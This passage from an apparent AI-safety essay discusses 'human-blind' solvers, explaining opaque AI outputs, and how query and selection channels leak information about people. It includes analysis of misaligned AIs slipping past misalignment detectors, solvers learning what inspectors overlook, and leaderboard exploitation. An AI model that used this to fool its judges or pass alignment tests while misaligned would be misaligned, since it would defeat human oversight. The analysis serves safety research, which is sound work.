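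Everyone in the field understands what the computer did, but nobody can explain why the colourings run out at 7,825, and there may be no explanation beyond the trillion cases. An AI that was excellent at explaining things could not help with that. The Riemann proof seems to be different, because much of its length was unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

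In engineering, a lack of understanding can be much more dangerous. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design a circuit that distinguished a high tone from a low one. The program generated random circuits on a reconfigurable chip, kept those that did best, and varied them over thousands of generations. It contained no information about people or electronics. The final circuit used part of a block of 100 cells and worked almost perfectly, but nobody could explain how. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held their values constant. It worked reliably only within the temperature range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved, and it worked less well on a different part of the same chip.

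Thompson could not have discovered this with a proof assistant. A proof contains everything that matters to its correctness, so a program that checks each line has checked the theorem for every case it covers. But the file that describes a circuit leaves out the silicon, the temperature and whatever linked the unconnected cells to the others, so a simulation based on the file would have predicted that those cells made no difference.

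Engineers therefore have to test designs, and tests provide much weaker assurance than a proof. If a design fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only once n exceeds about 3/p. So a thousand successes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. This holds only if the conditions in use are like those in the tests. An engineer can't predict from test results alone whether a bracket will hold in a hot kitchen or under a heavier lamp, because that requires knowing why it holds.

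An explanation also helps people notice what the specification left out. The specification for Thompson's circuit didn't require it to work in the cold, so his program didn't select for that. An engineer who could explain the design would have noticed immediately that it relied on temperature. A mathematician who cares only whether a theorem is true can do without an explanation, but people who use a bridge need someone to understand the design well enough to notice missing requirements. Assurance and understanding are therefore much harder to separate for physical designs.

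### The explanation dilemma

A solver can know a lot about people and still produce an opaque answer, as the Riemann proof shows. Claude learned from a vast amount of human writing. Anthropic reports that after an earlier result related to the hypothesis, Claude volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. It evidently knows a lot about how mathematicians work, but the proof it helped to find was still unreadable. AlphaGeometry has almost no knowledge of people, yet an Olympiad coach can grade its proofs because people chose the rules of geometry it applies, and students learn those rules.

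One reason for the difference may be how AI systems choose what to cite. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs tend to rebuild results from the foundations, where a person would cite a well-known theorem. In the experiment, the AI treated everything it could cite as equally good. A human reader can skip past a famous theorem but has to work through a reconstruction line by line, even if it proves the same result.

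Developers could try to fix this by training the solver to explain its answers well, but this conflicts with keeping it human-blind. A good explanation leaves out what the reader already knows and spends more time on what they will find hard. To do this deliberately, the solver has to predict what the reader knows and where they will get stuck, which means it has a human model. That model would be unusually risky, because the steps readers find hard are often the ones where they would miss a mistake.

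Tao's essay shows how much good exposition depends on the reader. He complains that AI writing often spends too long on trivialities and too little on the most original steps. It can also be too smooth. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy is hard to learn from, even though it is pleasant to read.

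But Tao's example also suggests a gap in the argument. An author may write a careful lemma because the step was hard, without thinking about readers, and the lemma still helps them because they tend to struggle in the same places. A human-blind solver could likewise record how many attempts each step took, which requires no model of anyone. How much this would help depends on whether the same steps are hard for people and for the solver. If a solver spends most of its effort on tedious calculations that a person would hand to a computer, readers who relied on its record would focus on the wrong steps.

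A solver could also aim for a short proof, which needs no human model either, only a program that counts lines. Cutting the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 must have made it easier to study. However, Sernau and colleagues also published a version meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines, nearly four times as many. This suggests that shortening an extremely long proof makes it more readable only up to a point.

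### A separate explainer

Developers can leave the solver unchanged and have another system explain its answers. This is the translator's job in reverse. A clear advantage over translating requests is that the explainer can't change the task, because it starts work after the answer is fixed. Operators also don't need to give the solver anything the explainer writes.

Mathematicians tried this on the Riemann proof almost immediately. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide in the style of classical number theory. It was 164 pages long the day after the announcement and 265 pages a day later. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. In two days, an expert working with three general models had explained how the parts fit together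 and listed what remained unexplained. McBurnett mentions two shorter accounts that followed, a 45-page outline by Rubinstein and a 73-page one by Jimmie Adriazola, who specifies which steps are taken on trust.

This is encouraging, but the explainers were about as capable as the system that found the proof. A human-blind solver might be far better at mathematics than any explainer its developers would trust. Rubinstein also knows number theory and could tell when an explanation made sense.

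A kernel doesn't check prose, so an explainer can get things wrong or make a weak step sound convincing. In mathematics the damage is limited, because the theorem is still true even if a bad explanation confuses the reader. The reader can also demand that every claim in the explanation be linked to part of the formal proof, as Naskręcki's map links its steps to the Lean code.

The explanation of a physical design may determine whether anyone builds it. An explainer that understands people could persuade many engineers that Thompson's circuit is a clever and robust filter. The best protection is probably to treat the explanation as a prediction. If the explainer attributes the circuit's behaviour to certain cells, it should be able to predict what happens when an engineer disables them or warms the chip by twenty degrees. The engineer can run those tests without trusting the explainer. The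 tests catch explanations that are wrong about the circuit, but they can't reveal a danger that neither the explainer nor the engineer identifies.

### Reading the solver instead of its answers

People could also study what the solver has learned and do the explaining themselves. Hubinger includes a version of this, called microscope AI, among the 11 proposals. The idea comes from the researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a model to predict some set of data, then examine its internals with transparency tools to work out what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves. They don't use the model to make decisions or carry out tasks.

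Microscope AI suits a human-blind solver well because only the readers have to adapt. It also avoids the problem of persuasive explanations, since the model doesn't write any. But it is slower than using answers that a machine can check, because people have to understand each discovery before they can use it.

Reading the network also works only for knowledge that the network contains. A system that finds a proof by trying millions of steps may store effective search strategies in its network, but not the proof, and reading the network won't explain a particular lemma.

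Whether people can read such knowledge depends on how close it is to concepts they already have. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human chess ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Guessing would get 50% on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common. The parts of the network that people would most like to understand therefore seem to resemble human thinking least.

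### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn from a solver that knows nothing about them comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It had the rules and its own games, but no human games and no human feedback. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted ideas from its network and tried to teach them to people. They did it in four stages:

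1. They looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero prefers from a weaker one. Each pattern is a candidate for a concept.
2. They kept the patterns that AlphaZero's own games express better than human games do, since those are more likely to be new to people.
3. They tested whether each concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it. If the student then chose the stronger version's moves more often in fresh positions, they kept the concept.
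4. They showed examples to grandmasters.

Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024; Hou Yifan; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first tried to solve positions by themselves, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

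Four people are a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. An hour of hard chess puzzles may also help a little, whatever the puzzles are about. But the four players were among the strongest in the world and had little left to learn from ordinary practice, so the result is more impressive than it looks from the numbers alone.

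The teachability test is the most interesting part for the explanation dilemma. Schut and colleagues used a weaker machine as the learner to find out which ideas could be taught, without predicting what a grandmaster would find hard. The grandmasters then worked out the ideas themselves from positions and moves, with no written explanations from AlphaZero. Developers of a human-blind theorem prover could do something similar by keeping the lemmas that most help a weaker prover solve new problems and giving those to mathematicians to study.

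This worked partly because the readers were grandmasters, who can look at a strange move and see what it achieves twenty moves later. A beginner would learn very little from the same positions, and the people who most need a drug or a bridge explained to them are closer to beginners. The test also discards every concept that the weaker machine fails to learn, and nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on those concepts.

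## What a long series of queries and choices reveals

AlphaZero learned nothing from the grandmasters who studied its moves, because nobody fed their reactions back into it. A solver that people use every day for years may not stay so isolated. Even if each formal task reveals almost nothing about people, thousands of tasks together might reveal a lot, and so might thousands of small decisions about which answers to keep.

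Information can build up through two slow channels. The query channel carries information about what people want to know, through the tasks they set and the order in which they set them. The selection channel carries information about what people like. Whenever a user picks one of several answers, or developers pick one of several versions of the solver, they favour whatever pleases them, including flaws they fail to notice. How much each channel matters depends on how people run the solver:

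| How people run the solver | Query channel | Selection channel |
|---|---|---|
| It starts afresh for every task | The solver receives one query at a time | Choices decide which answers people use, but never reach the solver |
| It keeps a memory | Queries add up for as long as the memory lasts | Choices add up if the memory records them |
| Developers retrain it on its use | Queries from all users add up | Choices from all users add up |
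| Developers choose between versions | Queries matter only if developers use them as tests | Each choice shapes the version that people go on to use |

The first and last rows can both apply to the same solver. Even if a solver retains nothing between conversations, developers may have shaped it over years by keeping the versions they liked.

### How many bits can get through

Choosing one of eight outputs conveys at most 3 bits, because 8 is 2³, so 10,000 such choices convey at most 30,000 bits. For queries, the limit is

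H(Q₁, ..., Qₙ) ≤ H(Q₁) + ... + H(Qₙ)

where H(Qᵢ) is the uncertainty about query number i, in bits, before anyone sends it. A user who picks each of 10,000 tasks from a million possible ones conveys at most about 200,000 bits.

These are upper limits, and real users will usually stay well below them. A choice carries 3 bits only if all eight outputs are equally likely to be chosen and earlier choices don't help predict the next one. If the user picks the lightest bracket 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among the other seven, each choice carries only about 0.75 bits. Queries also tend to resemble earlier ones, which reduces the information each one adds.

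A series of queries can, however, reveal more than the sum of what each query reveals by itself. Suppose the chemist asks for a thrombin blocker under 50 euros a gram, and the next day asks for the same thing under 60. Together, the two queries suggest that the first answers weren't good enough, which neither suggests alone. The ceiling on what the queries can reveal still holds, because it counts all the information each query can carry, whatever that information is about.

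At Shannon's rate of one bit per letter, 30,000 bits is about ten pages of English. That is tiny compared with the text that trained AlphaProof, but ten pages on what bridge inspectors overlook could be very useful to a system trying to fool them. The solver, however, gets only a list of choices, such as "option 5, option 2, option 5", and has to find the pattern. It might learn that designs with thick ribs usually win, which is already a very narrow human model, but the list doesn't include the facts that inspectors exist or that thick ribs hide cracks.

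### Choosing answers that fool the judge

Selection can cause harm even if the solver never learns anything. Suppose one bracket design in 500 has a hidden flaw that makes it look better than any sound design. A user who asks for one design has a 0.2% chance of getting the flaw. If the user asks for eight and picks the best-looking one, the chance is 1.6%. With 1,000 designs it is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

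The solver could contain no information about people, and could even produce designs at random, because the user's choices take the place of a model of people.

Choosing among versions of the system has the same effect. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this "outer-loop" optimisation to be weaker than training on approval because it happens less often. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a made-up example to give another reason to expect this.

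Developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, and 90% of those ideas produce a misaligned AI, one that doesn't pursue what people want. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. The test is easy to get around, because a small change to a misaligned AI that fails it will produce a misaligned AI that passes.

If the developers train the AI to pass the test, the training will probably make that small change, and a pass then means almost nothing. The chance that the AI is aligned stays at about 10%. If they instead throw away any AI that fails and start again with another idea, the chance is

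(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Kumar and Garrabrant's transit designers are somewhere between these cases, because they debug a system that fails an audit instead of discarding it. The more their repairs consist of small changes that stop the alarm, the closer they come to training on the test. Starting again is safer but could mean paying for a new training run.

The 50% figure also depends on generous assumptions. By the post's own account, if only 1% of AIs are aligned, and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, then a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. A commenter adds that the ideas on the list may succeed or fail together, so the number of attempts matters. Suppose the test is the same as before, and it is equally likely that half of the ideas work or that none do. If the first AI passes, the chance that it is aligned is 75%. If the first five fail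 and the sixth passes, the chance is only 19%, because so many failures suggest that none of the ideas work. A passed audit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many other AIs failed.

(A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to a sharp division between the two uses of a test. It points out that ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some extent, and that some measures are better used in training and others better kept in reserve.)

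### How much a winning score exaggerates

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit on how misleading a selected result can be. They had data analysts in mind, who run many analyses and report the most striking one, but the result also applies to a judge who scores many outputs:

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I)

The symbols mean the following:

- φᵢ is the score that the judge gives to output i.
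- μᵢ is the score that output i would get on average if judges scored it many times.
- T is the number of the output that somebody selects, so φ_T is the winner's score.
- E is the average over many repetitions of the whole process, so the left-hand side is the average amount by which the winner's score is too high or too low.
- σ measures how noisy the scores are. If the errors follow a bell curve, it is their standard deviation.
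- I is the mutual information between the choice T and all the scores.

The information I is measured in nats here, so one bit is about 0.69 nats. When somebody chooses among m outputs, I is at most ln m.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 brackets out of 100, with errors of about 5 points, and the user takes the one with the highest score. Then I is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, and the winner's score is too high by at most

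5 × √(2 × 6.9) ≈ 18.6 points

on average. If all the brackets are equally good, the real figure is about 16 points, so the bound is fairly tight. The whole of that winning margin is luck.

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of outputs. Its limit is about 2σ for eight outputs, 3.7σ for a thousand and 5.3σ for a million. It shrinks when one output really is much better than the rest, because that output is chosen almost every time, whatever the errors are, and the choice then contains little information about the errors. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates and found that the exaggeration shrank as they made one candidate better.

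A choice can be good even if its score is inflated. If real differences in quality are as large as the judge's errors, and both follow bell curves, about half of the winner's lead is real. The hidden flaw in the bracket is worse because, if every judge misses it, the error isn't random and adding judges wouldn't correct it. Its effect on the score is then part of μ, and the bound doesn't include it. Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators shared many mistakes, so this limitation is serious for human judges.

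### What happened to reused tests

Machine learning researchers have worried about selection for years because they reuse the same test questions. When a team keeps the model with the best score, that score may be due to luck, and thousands of teams have chosen models this way using the same collections of photographs.

The damage was much smaller than many expected. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the most heavily used image collections. Models scored lower on the new tests, but each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the later models had only been exploiting the old test, their gains should have shrunk. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similarly surprising result at Kaggle,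 a website for machine learning competitions. Even with thousands of teams, rankings on the public data predicted rankings on unseen data very well.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models. For each design, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns. They compared picking the best combination on the final test, which textbooks forbid, with picking it on separate data. Picking on the test raised scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of designs hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, both methods chose the same combination nearly half the time. That fits Russo and Zou's result, since a combination that is clearly best will score highest on either set. However, a popular solver's users would make far more than 30 attempts.

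In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show how badly things can go when someone deliberately exploits a leaderboard's feedback. For pairs of language models, they generated thousands of random rules for deciding which model should answer each question. They submitted the rules to a simulated leaderboard, which published a result only if it was the best so far in some respect. They then kept the rules that seemed to do well and combined them by majority vote.

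With a separate published score for each kind of task, the combined system beat all the genuine models on the reused questions in 95% of trials. With only an overall score, it did so in 49%. It never came first on fresh questions. The random rules contained no information about the test, so all of the false progress came through the feedback.

Separate scores do more damage than a single overall score because a submission can be best in more ways. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the number of test questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With enough criteria, it grows with the square root. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. An engineer who scores brackets separately for strength, weight, cost and looks is therefore easier to exploit over a long series than one who gives each bracket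 a single score. They leave open how often this happens when nobody is attacking the test.

These experiments used automatic scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied selection by human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The site let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see what luck alone could do, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site.)

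The scores had margins of error of about ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, σ is about 10 points, and picking the best of 27 equally good versions would inflate the score by at most 26 points. A choice among 27 versions conveys less than 5 bits, so very little information can make a score misleading, much less than a system would need for a useful picture of its voters.

### What search histories reveal

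The Internet company AOL unintentionally provided the best-known evidence about queries in August 2006, when it published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced their names with numbers. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes the *New York Times* on how its reporters found user 4417749. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people called Arnold. She was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

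Identifying one person among 300 million Americans takes about 28 bits of information. The file contained about 31 searches per user, so one bit from each search would have been enough in principle.

Recent work suggests that some traits show up early in a history. Zaman and Garimella also gave their model only the start of each ChatGPT history discussed earlier. Among the users it eventually got right and kept right, it typically needed only the first 5% of the messages, the smallest amount they tried, to identify country and gender. It typically needed 70% to identify age. Limiting the length of a history would therefore do little to hide a user's country.

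Zaman and Garimella also had search histories for 212 of the Indian users. On their scale, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 for inferring gender from Google searches and 0.83 for inferring religion from YouTube searches. It did much worse at inferring how people had voted, and its best score there was 0.52, using ChatGPT messages. The gender score is less impressive than it looks, because 174 of the 212 users were men and guessing "man" every time would score about 0.74.

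All these readers started with a lot of knowledge about people. The reporters knew that Lilburn is a town and Arnold is a surname, and the models that infer traits from a single text rely on what they learned in training. A human-blind solver that receives 10,000 specifications lacks this knowledge, but it could still learn which tasks tend to follow which, for example that a cost limit is often loosened after a failed search. In the design with a translator, the search-log evidence applies mainly to the translator, which has this knowledge and handles every user's requests in the user's own words.

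### Defences and their costs

Operators can reset the solver after every task, which stops both channels from building up inside it, as long as developers don't later train on the records. Someone designing a single bracket would lose almost nothing, but a mathematician who has spent months on one problem would lose every intermediate result. The operators could save the proved lemmas and delete everything else, but the saved lemmas would still show what people had been asking about. Resets also don't stop a user from picking the best-looking of 1,000 designs. Resetting the translator as well would protect users' histories better, but the chemist would have to explain again how much bleeding is acceptable.

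A fixed list of questions limits the query channel more strictly. Each choice from a published list of 1,000 questions conveys at most 10 bits. If the operators run the whole list in a fixed order, the queries reveal nothing beyond the list itself. This would suit a survey of known open problems. But it wastes computing power on questions nobody currently needs answered, and it rules out follow-up questions, which provide much of the value of research.

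Decoy queries hide a user's real searches among invented ones. *TrackMeNot* (2011) describes a browser extension, first released after the AOL affair, that sends such decoys. Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, tried to separate real searches from decoys by grouping searches with related meanings and assuming that the largest group was real. In two one-day records of 79 and 131 searches, every search they picked was real, but they found only 15% and 25% of the real ones. In a longer record of 600 searches, only one in eight of their picks was real. Decoys thus worked better over a long period, at least against this simple method and for the three people in the test.

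Another approach puts the decoys inside the query. Mivule and Hopkinson (2025), in *Distortion Search*, add unrelated words to a search, so that a question about Honda cars might also mention Barack Obama. They acknowledge that the results become less useful the more they concern the decoys. This wouldn't work for a formal specification, because an extra condition changes the task. Operators would have to add whole decoy tasks, and nine decoys for each real task would require ten times the computation and hide at most 3.3 bits per task.

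Decoys protect the individual user, but they seem particularly unsuitable for a human-blind solver. To be convincing, they have to resemble the questions people ask, so they would give the solver more examples of human interests.

Noise weakens the selection channel. If a program reverses a random quarter of all yes-or-no verdicts before they reach the solver, each verdict carries at most 0.19 bits instead of 1. The user can still act on the true verdict. But the solver also learns more slowly which answers are good, and needs at least five times as many verdicts to get the same amount of information. By then it may have learned as much about the judge as it would have without the noise.

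Noise is more useful for protecting a test that developers use repeatedly. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who chooses each question in light of earlier answers. The worst-case error can grow with the square root of the number of questions, but the right amount of noise limits that growth to the fourth root. Ignoring constants, this means a factor of 10 instead of 100 after 10,000 questions, though the noise makes each answer less exact. Particle physicists already do something similar by disguising their data until they have decided which results to report.

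Withholding small improvements has a similar drawback. On one benchmark, Allouah and Duchi published a result only if it beat every earlier one by more than half a percentage point. The share of trials with a false winner fell from 93% to 67% with separate scores, and from 56% to 8% with a single score. Larger margins would block more false winners but also hide real progress.

Limits on retries may be the most practical defence against selection. Singh and colleagues propose that each company should test no more than about three versions at once and that the site should publish every score. Russo and Zou's bound on the exaggeration falls from 3.7σ to 1.5σ when the user chooses the best of three outputs instead of the best of 1,000. But the user may then miss a much better answer, especially on a hard problem where only one attempt in hundreds succeeds. There is no reason to limit retries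 for proofs, because Lean's kernel checks every attempt equally strictly.

For designs that people have to judge, users can keep the thousand attempts and have a second judge score only the winner. The second judge's errors didn't affect the choice, so on average they don't inflate the new score. This adds one evaluation, and it works only if users accept a disappointing result rather than sending new winners until one passes. It also can't correct a mistake that both judges make, and two engineers who learned from the same textbook may well approve the same faulty bracket.
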